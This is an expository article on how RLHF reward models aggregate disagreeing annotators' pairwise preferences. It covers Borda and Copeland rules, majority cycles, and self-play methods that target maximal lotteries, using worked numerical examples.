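# Self-play preference optimisation and majority preference among annotators who disagree

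## Pairwise preferences in a population that disagrees

Self-play preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on human judgments. After training a language model to continue text, developers adjust it with feedback from people who read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers usually use these choices to fit a numerical score to every response, then train the model towards high scores. Self-play methods replace the score with a contest between two models, each of which gains when people prefer its response, and search for a model that no rival beats. The choice between these approaches usually matters more when people disagree, because it then affects whose preferences the trained model follows.

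The score-based approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work that two research groups published independently in 2011, in which a system inferred its goal from comparisons between behaviours. Before then, a designer normally wrote the goal as a numerical reward. Comparisons suit language well because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The people who choose are called annotators, and the model being trained is called a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt.

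### Collecting and pooling comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI gathered comparisons for InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of its language model GPT-3. The company hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then split every ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. To save money, they usually had only one contractor label each comparison.

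These contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives a figure of 72% for its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, reports significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task similarly and tried to rate consistently.

An agreement rate of 73% is hard to interpret. Two annotators who flipped coins would agree half the time, and very different patterns of disagreement can produce the same 73%. If every pair of responses split the annotators 84 to 16, two annotators drawn at random would agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of comparisons. They would also agree 73% of the time if all annotators were unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest.

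Some of the disagreement is error. In the summarisation project, taking the most common label from three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if individual labelers' mistakes partly cancel out. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, where a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a warning that the information might be out of date. The annotator preferred the second answer. An annotator who preferred the first would probably have been wrong about a fact.

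Other disagreements have no such explanation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. All of them answer accurately, but most come from richer families and prefer other content, so training on their answers makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and greatly harms the students who need the grant.

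The two kinds of disagreement cannot be separated in the training data, because developers usually combine the labels without annotators' identities. Each entry contains only a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the annotator's identity "hidden context" because it influences the label but is never an input to the reward model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the standard pipeline, which are that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. The paper argues that these hold to varying degrees across tasks, content and annotators. The third is in doubt when a population is divided, as in the Pell Grant case, where there is no single signal to recover.

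### Population preference and margin

For a given prompt and two responses y and y', pooled comparisons estimate the population preference P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y'. If 60% of annotators prefer y, then P(y ≻ y') = 0.60 and P(y' ≻ y) = 0.40. The margin is P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y), which is 0.20 in this example. It ranges from −1, when everyone prefers y', to 1, when everyone prefers y, and is zero when the population splits evenly.

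*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to AI training, reports that most of the methods it covers take only these pairwise probabilities as input. This loses a good deal of information, because different populations can produce the same probability. A preference of 0.60 can come from a population in which 60% of people firmly want y and 40% firmly want y', or from one in which everybody is nearly indifferent and picks y six times out of ten.

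The definition extends from responses to policies. P(π ≻ π') is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π'.

### Two small populations

Two invented populations illustrate these quantities. In both, there is one prompt with three possible responses, a, b and c, and every annotator has a strict ranking of the responses and always answers according to it. Real annotators are less consistent, but this simplification means that all disagreement in the examples is between annotators.

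In the three-group population, 45% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c; 35% rank them b, c, a; and 20% rank them c, a, b. The first and third groups prefer a to b, so P(a ≻ b) = 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. The first and second prefer b to c, so P(b ≻ c) = 0.80. The second and third prefer c to a, so P(c ≻ a) = 0.55. Each cell below gives the share of annotators who prefer the row's response to the column's. A response compared with itself counts as an even split.

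| Three-group population | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| **b** | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| **c** | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, although no individual holds circular preferences. This is called a majority cycle. The textbook example, which Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) use in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, has three equal groups, but the groups don't have to be equal. For these three rankings, the paper's general test for a cycle reduces to whether every group is smaller than half the population, so that every two groups together form a majority. If the first group grew from 45% to 51%, the cycle would vanish and a would win every comparison.

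When Liu, Long and colleagues drew the shares of all six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. Cycles may be more or less common among actual annotators.

In the two-group population, 60% rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. Only the first group prefers a to b and to c, while both groups prefer b to c.

| Two-group population | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
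| **a** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **b** | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| **c** | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Here a is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each other response when the two are compared. The three-group population has no Condorcet winner. With three responses and no ties, a population has either a Condorcet winner or a majority cycle, but not both. With four or more responses it can have both, since three may form a cycle while a fourth beats all of them.

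### Scores and the standard training objective

RLHF turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.50, a lead of about 0.41 gives 0.60, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons can show how far apart two responses are, but not how good either is in absolute terms.

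The assumption is strict because it requires leads to add up. In the three-group population, a preference of 0.65 for a over b corresponds to a lead of 0.62, and a preference of 0.80 for b over c to a lead of 1.39. The lead of a over c would then be 2.01, which predicts that 88% of annotators prefer a to c. The true share is 45%. The two-group population does not fit either, even though it contains no cycle. The preference for a is 0.60 against both b and c, so b and c would need equal scores, yet everyone prefers b to c. No set of scores can match all the preferences in either population. With enough data, the fitted model ranks responses by their Borda scores, the probability that a response wins against a randomly drawn alternative.

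Once the reward model exists, training adjusts the policy π to maximise

E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected score of a response y drawn from π, averaged over prompts. The second penalises moving away from the reference policy π_ref, normally the model before this stage. A larger weight τ keeps the policy closer to π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are identical. Suppose the reference policy produces a, b and c equally often. A policy that always produces a then has a divergence of ln 3, or about 1.10, so with τ = 0.1 its penalty is 0.11. It improves on the reference policy only if it raises the expected score by more than 0.11.

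The penalty is useful because a reward model is accurate mainly on responses like those that annotators compared, and a policy that drifts far from them may exploit errors in the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add that the penalty preserves variety in the responses. Their method, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), optimises the same objective without a separate reward model by training the policy directly on the comparisons.

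### Games and equilibria

Self-play methods treat the preference tables directly as the payoffs of a game. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. The winner of a round gains one point, the loser loses one, and a draw scores nothing. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to a player who always chooses paper, and a player who always chooses paper or scissors can be beaten in the same way.

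Now suppose that a player picks each move with probability one third. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this player draws a third of the rounds, wins a third with paper and loses a third with scissors, for an average of zero. The average is also zero against paper, scissors or any mixture of the three moves, so no opponent can beat this player on average. A strategy that randomises in this way is called a mixed strategy. When both players use this one, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium if players may randomise.

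*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) applies this to language models. In its preference game, one player picks a policy π and the other picks π'. The first player's payoff is P(π ≻ π'), the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π', and the second player's is the remainder. Because the payoffs sum to one, replacing each with its margin over the other makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's optimal strategy. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than one half, and an equilibrium policy guarantees that much. Against any rival policy, annotators prefer its responses at least half the time on average.

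In the two-group population, the equilibrium is to produce a every time. The three-group population resembles rock-paper-scissors, since each response loses to another, but the margins are unequal, so an equal mixture is not the equilibrium. A policy that produces a, b and c a third of the time each wins against b with probability (0.65 + 0.50 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.45, so a rival that always produces b beats it. The equilibrium policy produces a with probability 0.6, b with probability 0.1 and c with probability 0.3.

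### Four meanings of satisfying a population

No other policy wins a majority against an equilibrium policy on average. Winning majorities is one possible aim for a system that serves people who disagree, and it requires only the pooled comparisons. In the two-group population, a policy achieves this aim by always choosing a.

Another aim is to choose the policy with the highest average utility, where a person's utility for a response is a number for how much they value it. Suppose the 40% value b at 1, c at 0.5 and a at 0, and the 60% value a at 1, b at 0.9 and c at 0. Always producing b then yields an average of 0.94, and always producing a yields 0.60. If the 60% instead value b at 0.1, the preference table stays the same, but the average for b falls to 0.46, below the average for a.

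A third possibility is proportional representation. The policy would produce a in 60% of its responses and b in the other 40%, matching the share of the population that prefers each. Any one user still receives a single response, so the proportions show only over repeated use.

Another aim is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. With the first set of values above, that means producing b about 91% of the time and a otherwise. Each group then gets about 0.91, whereas always producing a leaves the minority with nothing. With the second set, the best policy produces a about 47% of the time and b otherwise, which gives each group about 0.53. Halpern and colleagues describe two responses that have the same average utility, but only the first meets this aim. The first is worth 2 to everybody, while the second is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. For text that disproportionately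 affects a minority, Ouyang and colleagues make a similar suggestion, which is to give more weight to labelers who belong to that minority. This requires a record of who gave each label.

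## What a reward model learns from annotators who disagree

A fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda scores, even when no set of scores can match the annotators' preferences. A response's Borda score is its probability of being preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. Voters rank all the candidates, and each candidate gets one point for every rival a voter places below it. If annotators rank responses this way, a response's average points per annotator equal the sum of its win probabilities against its rivals. This sum orders responses the same way as the Borda score if every response is equally likely to be drawn as the alternative.

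### The Borda theorem

Fix a prompt and let D be the distribution from which developers draw responses for comparison. Suppose that there is enough data to know every population preference exactly, and that each response can have any score, whatever the others have. Training then minimises the loss

L(r) = −E[P(y ≻ y') · log σ(r(y) − r(y'))],

where y and y' are independent draws from D. The loss is low when the scores assign high probability to the choices that annotators make. The Borda score is B(y) = E[P(y ≻ z)], where z is also a draw from D and a response drawn against itself counts as an even split.

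The slope of log σ(t) is 1 − σ(t), and P(z ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ z). Collecting all the terms that contain r(y) gives

∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

This derivative is zero at the minimum, so for every response that D can produce,

B(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))].

The left side is the response's actual average win rate, and the right side is the win rate that the fitted scores predict. The two agree for every response, even when the predictions for individual pairs are wrong.

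Let f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))]. This function is the same for all responses, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. Since B(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score, which proves the theorem.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for B(y) to a 1929 article by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. They credit the theorem, in nearly this form, to *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009). Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF, with the annotator's identity as the hidden context.

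The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum, which is not always true. If everybody prefers one response to all the others, raising its score always lowers the loss further, so the score grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a unique minimum. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the penalty adds a term proportional to r(y) to the right side of the equation. That term also increases with r(y), so the order of the responses remains the same.

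Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the result on artificial data in which the alternatives were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an alternative's utility was the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, it was twice the number in half of the comparisons and zero in the rest. Every alternative's average utility therefore equals its number, so 1 is the best on average. But the Borda score is highest, at 0.90, for alternatives just below 0.8. The alternative at 1 scores only 0.55, the same as the one at 0.45. The scores learned by the researchers' model closely followed the Borda score rather than average utility.

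### Results for the two populations

If developers sample a, b and c equally often, the totals and fitted scores are as follows. Only differences between scores matter, so c's score is set to zero in both populations.

| Response | Three-group: sum of win probabilities | Three-group: fitted score | Two-group: sum of win probabilities | Two-group: fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1.10 | 0.48 | 1.20 | 1.24 |
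| **b** | 1.15 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 1.55 |
| **c** | 0.75 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Response b comes first in both. In the two-group population, it ranks above response a, the Condorcet winner, even though 60% of annotators rank a first. The fitted model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer b to a, but only 40% do.

The errors are just as large in the three-group population. The model predicts 0.48 for a against b, 0.63 for b against c and 0.38 for c against a. The true figures are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.55, so each prediction is about 0.17 too low. Every response wins one contest in the cycle and loses one, so these errors cancel in its total and the scores do not reflect the cycle.

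Without a KL penalty, the best policy for these scores always answers b. With one, the best policy produces each response with probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ). If the reference policy produces the three responses equally often and τ = 0.1, the trained policy in the three-group population produces b about 66% of the time and a about 34%. At τ = 0.01, b's lead of 0.07 in the score is enough for the policy to produce b more than 99.8% of the time.

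A small change in the mix of annotators can reverse such a small lead. If 2% of all annotators moved from the b, c, a group to the a, b, c group, the totals would be 1.14 for a and 1.13 for b, and unpenalised training would produce a policy that always answers a. Munos and colleagues give a similar example with three types of annotator in almost equal numbers, where a tiny change in the proportions switches the reward-maximising policy from one response to another.

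Annotators can also cause such a switch on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences, and that reward models inherit the problem. In the three-group population, the 45% who rank a first want a to overtake b. They already vote for a over b, but if some of them, making up 6% of all annotators, claimed to prefer c to b, b's total would fall to 1.09 and a would win with 1.10.

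### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

The theorem applies to labels that preserve the proportions of the disagreement. Labels do this when developers collect many comparisons with one annotator each, as OpenAI usually did for InstructGPT, because 65% of the labels for a and b will then favour a. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers instead keep only the majority vote for each pair and treat the minority's votes as noise. This changes every win probability above one half to 1 and every one below it to 0.

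After this step, a response's sum of win probabilities is the number of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking candidates by this number is the Copeland rule, named after Arthur Copeland, who proposed it in 1951. In the two-group population, a beats two rivals, b beats one and c beats none, so the reward model now prefers a. A choice in data processing changes the trained model even though the annotators and their answers are the same.

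In the three-group population, each response beats one rival. The fitted scores are therefore equal, so with any KL penalty the best policy is the reference policy, and training on perfect majority labels would not change it. With real data the scores would rarely be equal, and errors in the sample would determine which response scored highest.

This difference between raw and majority labels explains an apparent disagreement between sources. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the self-play algorithms, describes training a reward model as "akin to computing Copeland Winners", while Halpern and colleagues link it to Borda. Swamy and colleagues describe the Copeland winner in words as the option that beats the most others, but their formula adds up the margins. Each margin is 2P − 1, where P is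 the win probability, so adding margins gives the same order as adding win probabilities, which is Borda's rule.

The difference does not show in their example because annotators are either unanimous or evenly split on each pair of options. The margins are therefore all 1, 0 or −1, and adding them amounts to counting wins minus losses. In the three-group population, the margins add up to 0.20 for a, 0.30 for b and −0.50 for c, so the formula selects b, but counting wins gives a three-way tie. The formula is therefore comparable to Copeland for majority labels and to Borda for raw labels.

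### Dependence on the sampled responses

A Borda score is an average over rivals, so it depends on which rivals the developers sample. Suppose the model generating responses for the three-group population rarely produces c, and the sample contains 45% a, 45% b and 10% c. The Borda scores are 0.56 for a, 0.46 for b and 0.39 for c, so a wins instead of b. If the sample is 90% a, with b and c at 5% each, the scores are 0.51 for a, 0.38 for b and 0.53 for c, so c wins. Any of the three responses can therefore come first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

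Munos and colleagues observe that a reward model implicitly compares each response with the distribution it was trained on. They contrast it with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts which one an annotator would choose. The preference model's prediction for a pair does not depend directly on how often that pair appears in the data, although it will normally be less accurate for rare pairs.

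The dependence matters more when developers repeatedly collect new comparisons from the trained policy and fit a new reward model to them. In the three-group population, if the policy mostly produces b, the new reward model scores a highest. If the policy mostly produces a, the reward model scores c highest, and if it mostly produces c, the reward model scores b highest. With strong enough optimisation in each round, the policy would keep cycling from b to a to c and back to b.

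Near-duplicate responses have a similar effect. Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, and the number of wordings in a dataset may have little to do with what people want. Suppose we add a reworded copy of b to the three-group population, and annotators split evenly between the copy and the original. The sums of win probabilities become 1.75 for a, 1.65 each for b and its copy, and 0.95 for c. Response b loses its lead to a because the copy adds 0.65 to a's sum but only 0.5 to b's. Adding exact copies has no such effect on the equilibrium of the preference game.

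Procaccia and colleagues call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a near-copy of a response leaves the existing scores almost unchanged and gives the copy nearly the same score as the original. They prove that standard reward fitting lacks this property. To remedy this, they give less weight to responses with close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and set its weight to the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response in the dataset.

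One of their illustrations places responses at three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When they add a near-copy of one of the 0.375 responses, it and the original have a combined weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. In the three-group population, splitting b's original weight equally between b and its copy would restore the original Borda scores, with b ahead of a.

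They also ran a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard reward model gave its highest average score to descriptions about romance when the near-duplicates were left out, but to descriptions about art when they were included. The weighted version produced roughly the same averages on both datasets.

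The experiment shows that the problem can arise with text and trained networks, but the annotators were simulated and the researchers constructed the duplicates. They draw no conclusion about how common the problem is. The remedy also assumes that people feel much the same about any two responses that are close together in the space. Two answers that differ only in one wrong number may be close together, yet annotators may strongly prefer the correct one.

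### Reward models with few parameters

When a reward model can set each response's score independently, the Borda theorem guarantees that if every annotator ranks one response above another, the higher-ranked response gets the higher score. This is because each annotator gives it at least one more Borda point. In practice, developers fit one function with a limited number of parameters to all prompts and responses, so changing the score of one response changes others.

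Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) show in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the guarantee can then fail. In their setting, a fixed list of numerical features describes each response. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and each annotator's preferences also come from such a sum. They prove that for the Bradley–Terry loss, and for a wide range of other convex losses, the fitted reward can rank one response above a second even when every annotator prefers the second.

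*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example that needs only one annotator, shown here with convenient numbers. Three responses have two features each: p is at (1, 0), q at (0, 0) and s at (−0.01, 0.01). The annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1, so p is worth 0.5, s is worth 0.005 and q is worth 0, and the annotator ranks them p, s, q. Suppose that the vector of the reward model's two weights must have length 1.

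The reward model fits three comparisons. In two of them, p differs from the other response by about 1 on the first feature and hardly at all on the second, so a large weight on the first feature reduces the loss a lot. In the third, q and s are so similar that the loss is nearly the same whichever ranks higher. The best fit therefore puts almost all the weight on the first feature. This gives p a score of about 1, q a score of 0 and s a score of about −0.01, which places s below q.

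Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on the weights as a budget, which goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. This limit can arise even if developers don't set one. When annotators disagree about a pair, any large gap between the two scores contradicts some of them, so the loss from disputed pairs keeps the weights small. The model can then fit disputed preferences between very different responses rather than a unanimous preference between two similar ones.

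More flexible models can fail in similar ways. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with bounded parameters. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the compared pairs all differ by the same amount and their differences are spread evenly over all directions. Choosing pairs more carefully might therefore help, although real datasets are unlikely to come close to this ideal. Ge and colleagues instead propose fitting linear rewards with a method based on the Copeland rule that explicitly requires the reward to respect unanimity.

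These constructed failures show that standard training offers no guarantee, but not how often a large reward model, which usually learns its own features, misranks a pair of responses on which all annotators agree. Large groups of annotators also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and one response is better on all of them.

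### Arguments for and against Borda

The usual argument for the Borda count is that it favours widely acceptable responses. In the two-group population, 40% rank b first and a last, and everyone else ranks b second. In the three-group population, 20% rank b last, compared with 35% for a and 45% for c. A developer who has to give everyone the same answer might reasonably prefer b in both cases.

Maskin gives a more formal defence of the Borda count in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem assumes that society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Maskin considers this condition too strict because it stops a voting rule from responding to how strongly people feel. He relaxes it just enough to allow this, and proves that the Borda count is then the only rule that also satisfies several other standard requirements.

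The two-group population shows how rankings might indicate strength of preference. The 60% place b directly below a, while the 40% place c between b and a. Borda therefore counts the minority's preference for b over a as two steps and the majority's preference for a over b as one. The minority contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 in favour of b and the majority contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 in favour of a, so b leads by 0.20.

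But the number of steps is only a rough guide to strength. A majority that values b almost as much as a can give the same rankings as a majority that hardly values b at all. Borda chooses b in both cases, although a can have the higher average utility in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that each annotator in effect contributes a response's percentile among the alternatives, which limits the influence of very strong preferences. This disadvantages the low-income students in their Pell Grant example. The researchers add that a system that caters to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

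The steps also depend on what else is in the sample. In the two-group population, b beats a only if c makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. Nobody ranks c first, and a policy trained on these scores would almost never produce it, so it is hard to see why its frequency should decide between a and b. This objection seems more serious for language models than for elections, where the list of candidates is fixed and public. A developer can reduce the problem by reweighting responses, but must then decide which ones count as similar.

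Critics of Borda also argue that it rewards blandness. Halpern and colleagues describe the concern that a response everyone finds tolerable can beat a distinctive one that many love and others dislike. Whether this is a fault probably depends on the prompt. A cautious compromise may suit a question about a family dispute better than a request for a poem.

Averaging over annotators can also fail to produce a sensible compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both kinds of label. The researchers attribute this to Borda-like aggregation,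 in which a harmful answer's high helpfulness can outweigh its harm. Their explanation fits the theorem, though most ways of averaging the two sets of labels would probably have given a figure between those for harmlessness-only and helpfulness-only training.

Scholars of voting have long argued about whether the Borda count or majority rule is better. *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* defends majority rule against the mathematician Donald Saari, a strong advocate of the Borda count. Developers take a side in this argument when they train a reward model, often without having considered it. Fitting the model to raw comparisons follows Borda, while first reducing the labels to majority votes is closer to Condorcet's position.

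## Maximal lotteries: the mixture of responses that no rival beats

Majority rule selects a in the two-group population, where a beats both b and c, but selects nothing in the three-group population, where every response loses to another. The preference game has an equilibrium policy in both cases because a policy can randomise. Voting theorists call this equilibrium policy a maximal lottery, where a lottery is a probability distribution over options and a maximal one does not lose on average to any other.

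### Why a maximal lottery always exists

For a given prompt, a maximal lottery is a policy π that achieves

max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

The minimum is the win rate of π against the rival π' that does best against it. The maximum is taken over all policies π, so the definition selects a policy whose lowest win rate is as high as possible.

To find that worst result, it is enough to check rivals that always give the same response. A rival that mixes several responses has a win rate equal to the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does as well as the mixture. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, therefore define a maximal lottery by one condition for each response y:

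Σ_x π(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0,

where M(x, y) is the margin of x over y.

Von Neumann's theorem implies that the two players' best guarantees add up to the total payoff of 1. Both players have the same options, so some policy guarantees each of them one half. The theorem requires a finite number of options, which is true of text if responses have a maximum length.

Some populations have more than one maximal lottery. If there are only two responses and annotators split evenly between them, no mixture beats any other, so every mixture is a maximal lottery. Brandl and Brandt note that there is only one maximal lottery when an odd number of voters have strict rankings, so adding one such voter to a tied electorate leaves only one.

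Linear programming can find the lottery quickly when the list of responses is short. A language model can produce far too many responses for this, so developers need the self-play algorithms in the next section.

### From voting theory to language models

Halpern and colleagues credit Germain Kreweras with introducing the idea, which he proposed in a volume of seminar proceedings published in 1965. Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. Brandl and Brandt add that Kreweras's version was majoritarian, meaning that it used the winner of each majority contest but not the margin. In the three-group population, this version treats a's 65% win over b and b's 80% win over c alike, so it gives each response a probability of one third and loses to a rival that always produces b. Fishburn's version uses the margins and avoids this loss.

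Several researchers later arrived at the same solution independently. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) studied systems that repeatedly choose between options, where the best choice can depend on context and the only feedback is which of two options won each comparison. Earlier work had usually looked for a Condorcet winner, but they thought it too strong to assume that one exists. They proposed the von Neumann winner, "a randomized policy that beats or ties every other policy". If the context is a prompt and the options are responses, the von Neumann winner is the equilibrium policy of the preference game.

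Swamy and colleagues call a maximal lottery a minimax winner. This can be confusing because voting theorists also use "minimax" for a rule that picks the single option whose worst defeat is smallest. In the three-group population, that rule always picks a, whose only defeat is by 55% to 45%.

Munos and colleagues described their target for language models as a Nash equilibrium. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proved that this equilibrium is Fishburn's lottery. The main step is showing that replacing win rates with margins leaves the best policy unchanged.

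The proof needs one more step if annotators can be indifferent, because the margin equals twice the win rate minus one only if a tie counts as half a win. Comparison data normally have no label for a tie, so indifferent annotators must still pick a response. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the result still holds if these annotators choose at random.

Annotators who are indifferent between two responses may favour the one they see first. Suppose 40% of annotators prefer y, 20% prefer y' and 40% are indifferent. Counting ties as half gives y a win rate of 60%. But if the interface always shows y' first and everyone who is indifferent clicks on it, the data will show a 60% majority for y'. Developers can reduce this problem by randomising the order.

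### The rule for three responses

A cycle of three responses has a simple formula. Suppose a beats b by a margin of m_ab, b beats c by m_bc, and c beats a by m_ca. A policy that produces the three with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c has the following margins:

- against a: p_c · m_ca − p_b · m_ab
- against b: p_a · m_ab − p_c · m_bc
- against c: p_b · m_bc − p_a · m_ca

A maximal lottery makes all three margins at least zero. It must give every response some weight. If p_a were zero, for example, the margin against b would be negative unless p_c were also zero, in which case the policy would always produce b and lose to a. The same argument applies to p_b and p_c.

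The three margins must also average to zero when weighted by p_a, p_b and p_c, because this average is the policy's margin against itself. Since none of them is negative and all the weights are positive, each margin must be exactly zero. Solving the equations gives

p_a : p_b : p_c = m_bc : m_ca : m_ab.

Each response gets a weight proportional to the margin between the other two.

In the three-group population, the margins are 0.30 for a over b, 0.60 for b over c and 0.10 for c over a. They happen to sum to 1, so the weights are 0.6 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.3 for c. The table compares this policy with alternatives. Each cell gives the win rate of the policy in that row against a rival that always produces the response at the top of the column.

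| Policy | Against a | Against b | Against c | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Always b | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Always c | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One third each | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Maximal lottery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The maximal lottery ties with every pure rival. Against a, for instance, its win rate is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.50. A reward model trained on raw comparisons instead leads to a policy that always produces b, which wins only 35% of the time against a. The lottery is a much smaller improvement over always producing a, which already wins at least 45% of the time against any rival.

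The weights balance wins and losses against possible rivals, so they don't have to match the sizes of the groups. This is why b gets so little weight even though 35% of annotators rank it first. Against a rival that always produces a, b loses by 0.30 and c wins by only 0.10, so the policy needs three times as much c as b to break even.

### How the mixture responds to small changes

Munos and colleagues use a cycle of preferences to argue that the equilibrium is more stable than the solution from a reward model. Their example has three types of annotator and three responses. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. On all other pairs, annotators of every type pick each response half the time. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each, for a small ε.

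Annotators who are indifferent about a pair don't affect its margin, so each margin equals the share of the type that has a preference. Response y2 beats y1 by 1/3 − ε, y1 beats y3 by 1/3 + ε/2, and y3 beats y2 by 1/3 + ε/2. The rule for three responses then gives y1 and y2 a weight of 1/3 + ε/2 each and y3 a weight of 1/3 − ε.

The reward model ranks responses by their sums of win probabilities, which are 1 + 3ε/4 for y1, 1 − 3ε/4 for y2 and 1 for y3. Without a KL penalty, the reward-based policy always produces y1 when ε is positive and y2 when it is negative. Changing ε from 0.01 to −0.01 therefore switches this policy entirely from y1 to y2, but only lowers the equilibrium weights of y1 and y2 from 0.338 to 0.328 each.

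Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of preferences. The example supports this claim less clearly than their claim about stability. When ε is 0.1, type 1 makes up only 23% of the population, but its favoured response, y2, has a weight of 0.38 in the equilibrium. Type 3 makes up 38%, and its favoured response, y3, has a weight of 0.23.

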